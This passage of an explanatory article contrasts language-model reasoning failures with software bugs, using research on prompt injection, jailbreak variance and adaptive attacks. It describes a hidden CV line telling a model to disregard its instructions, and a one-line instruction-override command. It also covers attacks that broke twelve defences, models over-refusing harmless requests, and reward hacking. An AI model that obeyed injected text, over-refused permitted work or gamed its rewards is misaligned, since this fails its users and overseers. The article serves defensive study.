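# Safety failures that come from how language models reason, and why they are harder to fix than software bugs

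## What is the difference between a reasoning failure and a software bug?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or fragment that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Chatbots and agents both run on this loop, and agents use tools such as a browser or a command line to act over many steps. Sometimes these systems do harm because of ordinary faults in the code around the model, such as a wrong setting, a missing check or a password left in a public file. At other times that code works correctly and the harm comes from the model, which may treat a stranger's sentence as an order from its owner or interpret a permission too broadly.

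An implementation bug is a fault in code or configuration that makes software depart from what its programmers intended. A reasoning failure is a harmful answer or action that follows from how the model interprets, ranks or argues from its instructions, while the software around it works as written. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an example in which a user asks the assistant to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files. The delete command works correctly, but the model has misinterpreted "clean up".

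### One stream of text

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a language model's input as a single continuous stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model receives as numbers. The stream contains the operator's instructions, the user's questions, the earlier dialogue, any retrieved web pages and the model's own reasoning, without the layout that separates the parties in a chat window.

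OpenAI's guide to "harmony", the input format of its gpt-oss models, describes how software assembles this stream. The application holds the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that names its source. Before the model runs, a small program called a renderer flattens the list. For each message, it writes an opening marker (token number 200006), the name of the role, a marker for the start of the content (200008), the content, and a closing marker (200007). The next message follows immediately. If the model calls a weather service, the service's reply goes between the same markers under the tool's name, and the whole conversation goes through the model again.

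The application stores the boundary between speakers as a field in a data structure, which ordinary code enforces every time. The model receives that boundary as a few numbers in a list that may contain many thousands, and how much the boundary affects the output depends on what the model has learned.

Ye and colleagues spell out what the model should learn from each label. User text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a reply. The model should use tool output but never obey it, and should trust its own reasoning and act on it. The labels therefore carry different amounts of authority. The rule that instructions from some roles outrank those from others is called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI ranks its own system messages first, then messages from the developer who builds an application on the model, then messages from the user. Under the Model Spec, tool output and quoted text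 have no authority unless a higher-ranked role delegates it to them.

### Where refusal and obedience come from

Nothing in the renderer enforces that ranking. The model acquires it in training, as it acquires nearly everything else about its conduct.

The first stage of training, on an enormous body of text, produces a model that will continue any input. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, then teaches it to respond as an assistant. Some of those examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes using this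 method to teach a model whose instructions take priority. The model responds to conversations in which two roles give conflicting instructions, and it is rewarded when it follows the role that takes priority. In the article's example, a developer has told a maths tutor model not to give answers away, and a student asks for just the answer to a factoring problem. A model that ranks the two instructions correctly starts the factoring and leaves the last step to the student.

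Training gives a language model a tendency to follow a rule such as "developer outranks user", but no line in the finished model states that rule, so an engineer cannot open a file and check that it is there. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, and training pushes the model towards it. The article also acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully match the document. Conventional software executes the rules that programmers write, whereas a language model runs on what it learned in training, which matches the written rules only as far as the training has succeeded.

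Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI's harmony format puts the chain of thought in a channel named "analysis" and the reply to the user in one named "final". In OpenAI's sample, a model asked for the sum of two and two restates the question, notes "Simple arithmetic" and then answers. On a hard task, the chain of thought can include plans, second thoughts and decisions about which tool to call. Unlike an ordinary program's log, it is in the same stream as the rest of the text, and the model conditions each later token on it. A wrong step can therefore lead to a wrong answer or action.

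The chain of thought is also an incomplete record. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how these models work internally, cites several studies in which models' chains of thought omitted cues that demonstrably influenced their answers. "Reasoning" in "reasoning failure" therefore has to cover all the processing between input and action, written down or not, which means that a model that writes no chain of thought can also have a reasoning failure.

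### A test for telling them apart

A failure is a reasoning failure if it would remain even if every line of surrounding code were correct. "Surrounding code" here means everything except the trained weights, including the application, the renderer, the tools, the permissions, and the code that carries out the model's arithmetic.

Suppose the renderer has a flaw that lets a user type the marker that opens a system message and have it treated as genuine. The user's words then reach the model under the system label. A model that obeys them is ranking its instructions as its makers intended, so this is an implementation bug, and a programmer can fix it by correcting the renderer. Now suppose the renderer works correctly and the same words arrive under the user label, but the model obeys them anyway because they read so much like a system message. This is a reasoning failure, and there is no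 faulty line of code to correct. Ye and colleagues argue that much of what goes wrong with untrusted text takes this second form, because models infer who is speaking partly from how the text sounds.

One word in the test needs care. "Correct" has to mean "does what the programmers intended", since plenty of bugs run exactly as written.

### A database query and a CV

The difference between a reasoning failure and a software bug is easiest to see where the two look most alike, as with prompt injection and SQL injection. In prompt injection, a model obeys text from an untrusted source as if it came from someone with authority. SQL injection is an old attack on databases (SQL is the language programs use to communicate with them). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber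 Security Centre, argues that the comparison their names suggest is dangerous. The centre is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which withholds most of its staff's surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

A bank's web page asks for a customer's name and looks up the balance in a database. A careless programmer builds the SQL command by inserting whatever the visitor types directly into it. This works when the visitor types a name. But if the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database has no way to separate the programmer's command from the visitor's text, so it executes both, and a stranger may gain access to every account.

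The fix is the parameterised query. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) gives a short example for this lookup, in which the programmer writes the command with a question mark as a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The structure of the command is fixed before the visitor's text enters it, so the database only compares that whole text with the names in the table. If someone types a command, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, adds that the method appeals to developers because all the SQL stays inside the application. Some parts of a query cannot take a placeholder, as GitHub's article points out, and programmers must protect those by other means. Where the method applies, it works for every possible input, including inputs nobody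 has thought of yet.

Now the CV. A recruiter's system gives a model an instruction, to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and then the CV itself. One candidate has put a line in the document that no human reader will see, telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The software extracts the text correctly, places it after the recruiter's instruction correctly and sends the result to the model. The model reads one stream in which two sentences ask for two different things. If it follows the second, the candidate gets the interview, and the software faithfully records the decision. (The Record lists the CV trick as one that works "at least in theory". Its real cases are attackers who extracted the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine and others who stole secrets through GitHub's Copilot.)

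David C explains that a database distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". A language model has no equivalent of the question mark that serves as a placeholder for data in a parameterized SQL query.

The hiring tool's failure is partly a software bug, because its developers pasted untrusted text next to their own instructions. David C faults developers who do this and then behave as though a robust boundary existed. Parameterised queries correct the same mistake in database code and end the SQL injection, but no equivalent correction exists for the hiring tool. Its developers could move the CV into a separate message under the tool label, which would mark the text more clearly. The model would still receive everything as one stream, though, and the outcome would still depend on how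 it weighs the label against the CV's words.

The mechanism of a language model does not distinguish data from instructions, but models trained on an instruction hierarchy often ignore commands buried in documents. David C therefore overstates the point a little when he writes that the technology makes no distinction between the two. He is more careful in his forecast, where he writes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Because the boundary between data and instructions usually holds in these models but is not enforced on every input, an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

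### The inherently confusable deputy

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as a form of code injection. The phrase adapts "confused deputy", which the systems architect Norm Hardy coined for a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy calls his account nearly true. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. A University of Texas lecture, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describes the steps. The compiler, unlike ordinary users, had permission to write to the system's billing file, because it recorded each user's computing usage there. A user then named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that file, and the notes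 overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy for both the system and the user, and it used the system's authority to do what the user wanted. The hiring assistant is in the same position. It has the recruiter's power to put people forward for interview, and a candidate without that power gets the assistant to use it on his behalf.

The two cases differ in their remedy. Engineers can rebuild the compiler to open the user's chosen file with the user's own permissions, and the operating system will then refuse the request. That makes Hardy's case an implementation bug, even though each component ran as coded. The hiring assistant's confusion arises when it reads the text, before file permissions are involved, and the word "inherently" marks this difference. David C concludes that builders can make such attacks less likely and less damaging but should plan for the risk that remains.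 That planning concerns the design of the system outside the model.

### What "emergent" means here

Researchers often call the behaviour behind such failures emergent. Here, that means nobody designed the behaviour and nobody could have inferred it from the training data.

Useful behaviour can also be emergent. Hu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards led models to write longer chains of reasoning and review their own work, though no programmer wrote a routine for either. Reinforcement learning has also produced unwanted habits. A model rewarded for safety may learn to refuse harmless requests, which OpenAI calls the classic example of such a shortcut. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, so they answered questions that have no answer. A plausible reason is that a grader that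 rewards only correct final answers gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

The second half of the definition is less obvious. If every command in a set of training conversations comes from a user and every document only describes something, an engineer could inspect each example and find no fault. Yet at least two rules fit the whole set. The model could learn to obey text that carries the user label, or to obey text that sounds like a command. These rules lead to different behavior only when a document contains a command, and by then the model may already be in use. Ye and colleagues cite a similar experiment, in which fine-tuning on fixed pairings of role and task led models to a shortcut that bypassed the role labels. OpenAI makes the general point in its account of the Model Spec that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended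 ways when the situation changes.

Researchers can often explain an emergent behaviour after it appears, even when they had no way to foresee it. The behaviour can also develop from patterns that were already in the model. Some of the studies in Hu and colleagues' survey find that the internal patterns behind backtracking exist before reasoning training starts, and that the training mostly reshapes them.

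### Mixed cases

In everyday usage, "bug" can mean either kind of fault. OpenAI writes that when training inadvertently teaches a model behaviour that conflicts with OpenAI's Spec, it treats this as "a serious bug" and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. The label is a sensible way to signal priority, but the fault is still a reasoning failure in the sense used here, because the application code may have no errors.

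Some harms have both kinds of cause. Suppose the hiring assistant should only read and score CVs, but someone has misconfigured it so that it can also send invitations. One CV contains a hidden line telling the assistant to invite the candidate, and it does. The invitation went out because the setting was wrong and because the model treated the hidden line as an instruction, a combination that also occurs in real incidents with agents. The test gives a clear answer only when it is applied to each part of the harm separately. Correcting the setting would stop the invitation, but the candidate's score would still be inflated. A model that ignored the hidden line would not send the invitation, but it would still have the unneeded permission, which could lead to harm if something else went wrong.

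A bug in the training software can also cause a reasoning failure. For example, a faulty grading script might reward wrong answers during reinforcement learning. Fixing the script does not correct a model that has already learned from those rewards.

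## Why can a reasoning failure not be patched like a bug?

Correcting a faulty grading script does not remove the bad habit a model has already learned from it. Developers have to train the habit out, and afterwards they can usually show that it has become rare, but not that it is gone. Several facts about language models contribute to this, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

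### No line to change

A programmer who can reproduce a fault can trace it step by step to the instruction that causes it. In a language model, however, the weights that produce a harmful answer also produce harmless ones. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), a case study of fine-tuning, reports that a model's safety does not even have its own set of internal directions.

Researchers can still influence such behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, averaged a model's internal activations on safe examples and on unsafe ones. Adding the vector difference between the two averages while the model was answering made harmful answers more frequent. One vector can therefore shift how readily a model refuses, but it affects many requests. A developer who wants to correct one misjudgement needs a change that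 affects little else.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a way to correct a model with a small patch that developers can ship between major releases. The patch is a prefix, a short sequence of extra numbers placed before the model's input and trained to move its answers towards those of a safer reference model. It adds 0.003% to the model's parameters. The patch reduced toxic, biased and harmful answers while preserving fluency. LoRA, a common method of light fine-tuning, reduced the risks somewhat more but needed about 200 times as many parameters. The patch changes the probabilities of the model's answers, and the paper leaves open how well it withstands stronger attacks designed to defeat it.

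### What a small failure rate adds up to

Suppose a correction reduces an attack's chance of success to p per attempt. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 10,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 10,000 attempts |
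|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | practically certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correct code patch puts the path it covers in the bottom row of the table. A parameterised query blocks every injected SQL command, even after a billion attempts, although the attacker may find another hole elsewhere on the site. Retraining moves a model down through the other rows, and each tenfold improvement makes the attacker work about ten times as long for the same chance of success.

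Small risks add up in the same way during ordinary use. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model would produce one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is again about 63%.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Real attempts can violate both assumptions. An average rate of one in 10,000 could mean that every harmful request succeeds once in 10,000 runs, so an attacker can repeat one request until it works. It could also mean that one request in 10,000 always succeeds and the rest never do. Repeating a single request would then be almost useless, and the attacker would do better to vary the wording. An attacker who learns from each failure improves his odds, so the formula understates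 his chances.

### Failures that come and go

Angell and colleagues' measurements place real models somewhere between those two extremes. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five fairly small models. When the software always picked the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. They then had the software pick tokens partly at random, as most chatbots do, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The same model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and none to the other 26%.

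The usual first step in debugging is to reproduce the fault, which is unreliable with a language model. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each. The runs varied the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens. A second model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different labels on different runs. Even at temperature zero, which should remove chance, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds. Larsen attributes these changes to rounding differences in the graphics processors and to noise in the labelling. For one of the models, a single run agreed with the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time. If a developer tries a reported failure once and gets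 a refusal, that is therefore weak evidence against the report.

It also matters whether a model keeps making the same mistake or a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the scattered part. If the correct answer to a question is A, a model that answers B every time has only bias, while a model whose answers vary between B, C and D has a lot of variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

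Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. The models' errors were least consistent on the questions where they reasoned longest. To check whether this was simply because harder questions call for longer reasoning, the researchers divided the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was markedly less consistent than the shorter half, although its accuracy was about the same. Dividing the attempts at programming tasks by number of actions gave a similar result.

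However, when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and inconsistency fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning does not always make models less consistent. The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Error-incoherence is also a share, so it can rise while the total number of errors falls.

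Developers can collect examples of a consistent error and train against them, but scattered errors don't come from a single wrong rule. Averaging several answers helps, and in a test with o4-mini the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. But an agent that has deleted a folder cannot average that action with four others it might have taken. The study's method works only on tasks with a known right answer, because bias is undefined without one, and the study does not establish why longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors.

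### More phrasings than anyone can test

Even with a perfectly consistent model, developers would still have to deal with the many ways a request can be worded. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, asked GPT-4o which tools one needs to break into a car. It refused in English and in Japanese, but answered a version that involved both languages. They suggest that the safety training contained examples in each language but none that combined the two. (This is more an illustration than a measurement, because the Japanese sentence asks about breaking a car, not breaking into one, and the paper prints only one reply to each version.) Training on mixed English and Japanese might close that gap. But with 50 languages, there are 2,450 ways to ask in one language and request an answer in another, even without rewording the question. Developers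 cannot check every case, so they rely on training to carry over to cases it did not cover, which it often does.

The change does not have to be hostile, either. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewrites of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) kept the request unchanged and added retrieved documents around it, as many search assistants do. The guardrails, which in this study were separate models that judge whether a request or an answer is safe, changed their verdict on about 11% of requests and 8% of answers, mostly from right to wrong.

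Deliberately searching for wording that works does far more damage. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a test of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers argue that designers usually test a defence against a fixed collection of old attacks, or against automatic methods that ignore how the defence works, while a real attacker can study the defence first. They built attacks that run in a loop, proposing inputs, scoring them against the defended model, keeping the promising ones and using the results to propose better ones. They ran this loop with gradient methods, reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the inputs. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

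| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | adds a prompt optimised against known attacks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on attack examples | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model on attack examples | every case tested |
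| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on attack examples | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | a separate detector screens the text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | a separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | every case tested |
| MELON | reruns the task with a dummy request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows the design |

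In the original reports, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. On the standard attacks in one benchmark, MetaSecAlign let through 2% and the two prompting defences as little as 1%. Those figures may well have been accurate for the attacks tested. But defences built from recorded attacks tend to learn those particular attacks, and new attacks may not resemble them. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants as a group succeeded every time.

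The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences on different benchmarks. They also gave the attacker ample computing power and, in some tests, feedback such as a detector's confidence score. They wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A website that blocks users after a few suspicious messages would give an attacker far fewer chances to refine an attack. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

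### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), claims to have proved that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". This is a more general claim than the twelve broken defences can support, since they don't show that a thirteenth will break. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and the quotation comes from NIST's announcement that June, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*.

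The proof starts from a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and prohibited ones. It treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the proof is valid. The main theorem also assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power.

Vassilev first shows that there are infinitely many prohibited prompts. If there were finitely many, one would be the longest. Adding harmless words to it would produce a longer prompt that still makes the prohibited request, which is a contradiction.

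The main argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns the claim, for a number n and a prohibited prompt x, that every program that prints x is longer than n bits. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the claim is true of infinitely many prohibited prompts. Suppose a program searches through prohibited prompts and possible proofs in order of length, stops when the checker accepts a proof of the claim for some prompt, and prints that prompt. Apart from a fixed part, the program contains only the number n, and writing down a million takes about 20 bits, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits. If it ever stopped, it would print a prompt that, according to a valid proof, no program that short can print. The program therefore never stops, which means the checker cannot verify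 the claim for any of the prohibited prompts of which it is true.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompt will evade any policy, but that does not follow from the theorem alone. The unprovable claim is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, which has no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. For example, a crude policy might prohibit every prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies to them, yet a one-line filter blocks them all. The proof even requires some procedure for recognising prohibited prompts, because its search program has to go through them one by one.

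The theorem implies that guardrails always leak only if we also assume that the policy prohibits certain meanings and that no finite rule picks out exactly the texts with those meanings. Vassilev argues for this by listing ways that ambiguous language defeats filters. The argument is plausible, but it is about language and models, so it needs evidence of the kind that Nasr and colleagues collected. The theorem's generality is also a problem. Vassilev applies it to every AI system on the grounds that they all compute, but databases compute too, and a parameterised query is still secure because it doesn't require interpreting what the visitor's text means.

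Real models accept prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a complete list of the prohibited ones exists in principle. Vassilev gives a companion theorem for this case and, more usefully, points out that nobody has the resources to go through every possible prompt.

Even if Vassilev's conclusion is accepted in full, it shows that a successful prompt exists but not how hard it is to find. He stresses that the proof doesn't tell attackers how to find one, and he advises organisations to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. He told NIST that the goal is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford.

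### No exact standard of correct judgement

The premise missing from the proof also makes repair harder in practice. Before a programmer can declare a bug fixed, she needs to know what the program should have done. For the bank's database lookup, the requirement is exact. Vassilev gives an example of a request without such an exact requirement, in which someone asks to be shown how people break the encryption systems that banks use. A historian, a student of cryptography or a thief could ask this in the same words, so no rule about the words alone can produce the right answer for all three.

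Models are least consistent on requests where people have not clearly settled what is acceptable. In Larsen's data, 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses fell under the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. The labels are also open to dispute. When Larsen had two models label the same responses, they agreed on 89% of them. Nasr and colleagues warn that such automatic judges can also be manipulated, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. If two graders disagree about one response in nine, a developer cannot conclude much from an improvement of one percentage point.

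Conventional software also has vague requirements, such as that a menu be easy to use. Programmers can usually separate these from the requirements that matter for security, such as who may read a file, and define the security requirements exactly. With a language model, the security decision itself is often a vague judgement.

### Costs elsewhere

Because the boundaries are unclear, corrections also have side effects. A developer who trains a model to refuse more ambiguous requests will turn away more historians as well as more thieves. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) hypothesises that any attempt to minimise the remaining risk must make the system less useful or harder to use. Medical and legal discussions are typically affected because they share vocabulary with harmful requests. "Must" is strong, since a better model could distinguish some of those cases without becoming less useful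 or harder to use. The trade-off is more convincing for a given model or filter at a given time. Nasr and colleagues observe that the detectors in their study could not flag many of the successful attacks without raising more false alarms on innocent text.

Retraining can also harm behaviour that nobody meant to change. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on security data about phishing, malware and similar threats improved their performance in that field but made their baseline safety worse. The fine-tuning was meant to teach a new skill, not to repair a fault, so the result shows only that further training can erode safety. How often repairs have this effect depends on the training method.

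Fine-tuning a model to fix one failure changes weights that the model also uses for unrelated requests, so the fix can cause failures elsewhere. Code changes can cause regressions too, and programmers guard against them with tests. But most programs consist of parts with limited connections, so a change to the billing module seldom affects the spelling checker.

### Software that also resists patching

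The contrast with software is easy to exaggerate, because software bugs are also hard to eliminate. Williams-King and colleagues cite figures of 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines for the average professional codebase. NASA got one 400,000-line application down to 0.01 per thousand, or about four in total, at a cost of about $30 million a year. Few companies would spend that much on an online shop, so most software runs with thousands of undiscovered bugs, any of which could let an attacker in.

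Williams-King and colleagues compare prompt injection with memory corruption, in which an attacker exploits a bug to overwrite parts of a program's memory and often ends up controlling the whole system. Both problems arise when a system doesn't properly separate data from commands. Memory errors account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities, and decades of research have not made C and C++ safe from them. The lasting remedies are to prove mathematically that the code is free of such errors, which is very laborious, or to write it in a language such as Rust or Python that rules most of them out. Williams-King and colleagues also compare the search for new jailbreaks with the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks the defender has never seen. In both, attacking takes much less effort than defending. By their account, a one-line command to disregard earlier instructions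 worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months.

Safety training is also a retrofit, since developers add safety to a model after it has learned nearly everything else. The protocol that directs traffic between the internet's large networks is a precedent. It had no way to check whether a network owned the addresses it claimed, so an operator could divert other people's traffic, by mistake or on purpose. A complete redesign would be very expensive, so engineers have proposed adding cryptographic checks and building secure layers on top. Williams-King and colleagues see the protocol as a warning about the gaps that retrofits leave. It is also a reason for some optimism, since the internet has been useful for decades despite this weakness.

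They use the same protocol to illustrate reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. A network that falsely advertises a short route exploits the shared route calculation in much the same way. Some malicious software already defeats tests by checking whether it is running on an analyst's simulated computer and behaving harmlessly if it is. They recommend mathematical guarantees, of the kind engineers use for critical systems, where failure would be catastrophic, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to formalise something like human intentions well enough to prove theorems about it.

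C programs as a class have stayed vulnerable to memory errors for decades, but a programmer who finds a particular error can remove it completely. Developers can make a known jailbreak work less often, but they may not be able to eliminate it. The history of memory errors suggests where a lasting remedy might come from, because the solution there was to change the environment in which programmers worked instead of fixing errors one by one.

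Failure rates also matter in themselves, and they tend to be lower in newer models. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, which drew 10,000 samples, Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024, gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests. Olmo-3-7B, a model of about the same size released in 2025, did so for 18%. The two have different developers, so age is only one possible reason for the difference. In Larsen's data, Qwen3-8B refused 92.5% of the time, and its predecessor, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 81.3% of the time. The share of prompts on which the verdict changed between runs was similar, at 27.7% for the newer model and 26.3% for the older. Both experiments used plain harmful requests, so they measure resistance to blunt or repeated asking, not to an attacker who adapts.

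## How does a model mistake who is giving it an instruction?

Ye and colleagues claim that a language model infers where a piece of text came from mainly from how it sounds, and much less from its role label. The model then gives some of the user's authority to a sentence on a web page that reads like a user's request, even though the sentence arrived under the tool label. They call this role confusion. If they are right, a prompt injection can succeed even if the model never ranks a web page above its user, because the model mistakes the page's text for the user's.

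Earlier studies showed that models often break the instruction hierarchy, but could not establish whether the models misidentified the speaker or identified the speaker correctly and ignored the hierarchy.

### When the system and the user disagree

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 pairs of instructions that no single answer could satisfy. In one case, the system message asked for at least ten sentences, and the user asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The researchers combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six kinds of conflict, such as language, capital letters and length. They ran each pair twice, swapping which instruction came from the system message and which from the user, for a total of 1,200 test cases. They chose instructions that a program can check.

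| Model | Follows a single instruction | Follows the system instruction when the user's conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 46% |

The first column is for short prompts, and the second averages over short and long prompts and several ways of arranging the messages. A compromise counts as a failure, so a low figure doesn't mean the model always followed the user. Still, these models could nearly always write ten sentences when that was the only request. A line in the system message saying the model must always follow the instruction raised GPT-4o's score to 64% on short prompts, the best result in the study.

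When the user's message contained both instructions, all six models also tended to choose lowercase over capitals, and biases like this often overrode the system message. The conference version, *Control Illusion* (2026), adds that framing an instruction in terms of authority, expertise or consensus influenced models more than the system and user roles did. This fits role confusion well, since these framings consist entirely of wording.

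It doesn't prove role confusion, though, because a model could recognize which text is the system's and still follow the user. The models seldom mentioned the conflict in their answers. Llama-3.1-70B did so most often, in 20% of cases, and in those cases it followed the system instruction 31% of the time and the user's 38%. So even when it mentioned the conflict, it usually didn't follow the system instruction, but it may not have known which instruction ranked higher. Separating the two explanations required looking at what happens inside the model before it answers.

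### How a role probe works

While a model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activation. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off these activations. A probe trained on real conversations to tell user text from reasoning, answers and tool output might learn to recognise style instead of role, because the two always go together in that data. For example, text labelled as user text also tends to look like questions, so the probe might learn to recognise questions. Its results would then suggest that style determines role, but only because the training data linked the two.

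Ye and colleagues got around this by keeping the text constant. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made five versions of each, changing only the role label around it: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, or tool output. They trained the probe only on activations from the passage, excluding those from the label tokens. They also inserted filler text so that the probe couldn't identify a role by its usual position in the conversation. The probe could therefore learn only how a label affects the model's activations on the text that follows it.

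Let *h* be the activation of one token at one layer. For each role *r* the probe has a list of weights *w_r* and a constant *b_r*, both fitted in training, and it computes

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w_r* · *h* + *b_r*) / Σ_s exp(*w_s* · *h* + *b_s*)

where the sum runs over all the roles *s*. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The paper calls the score for the reasoning role "CoTness" and the score for the user role "Userness"; "reasoning score" and "user score" will do here. By default they come from the middle layers, averaged over the tokens of a passage.

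P(*r* | *h*) is the probe's estimate of which label surrounds a token, given the activation. The model doesn't compute this number, and it might not use the pattern the probe found.

### Right label, no label, wrong label

The first test used a short conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, how to grow tomatoes. With the correct labels in place, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's words and 5% for the model's answers. This checked whether the method worked on conversations, which the probe had not been trained on.

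Then the researchers removed every label. A probe trained only on the effect of labels should have had nothing to detect, but the reasoning text still scored 83%. Finally, they put the whole conversation under the user label, as if someone had pasted it into the chat box. The reasoning text scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

The result without labels is the most informative because it shows that the style of the text affects the activations in nearly the same way as the label does. The test with false labels shows which has the stronger effect when they conflict.

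One conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, so Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 conversations and four models. This time they put text written by real users under the tool label. An agent receives the same kind of input when a web page contains text that sounds like a request.

| Model | User score under the user label | User score under the tool label | Tool score under the tool label |
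|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

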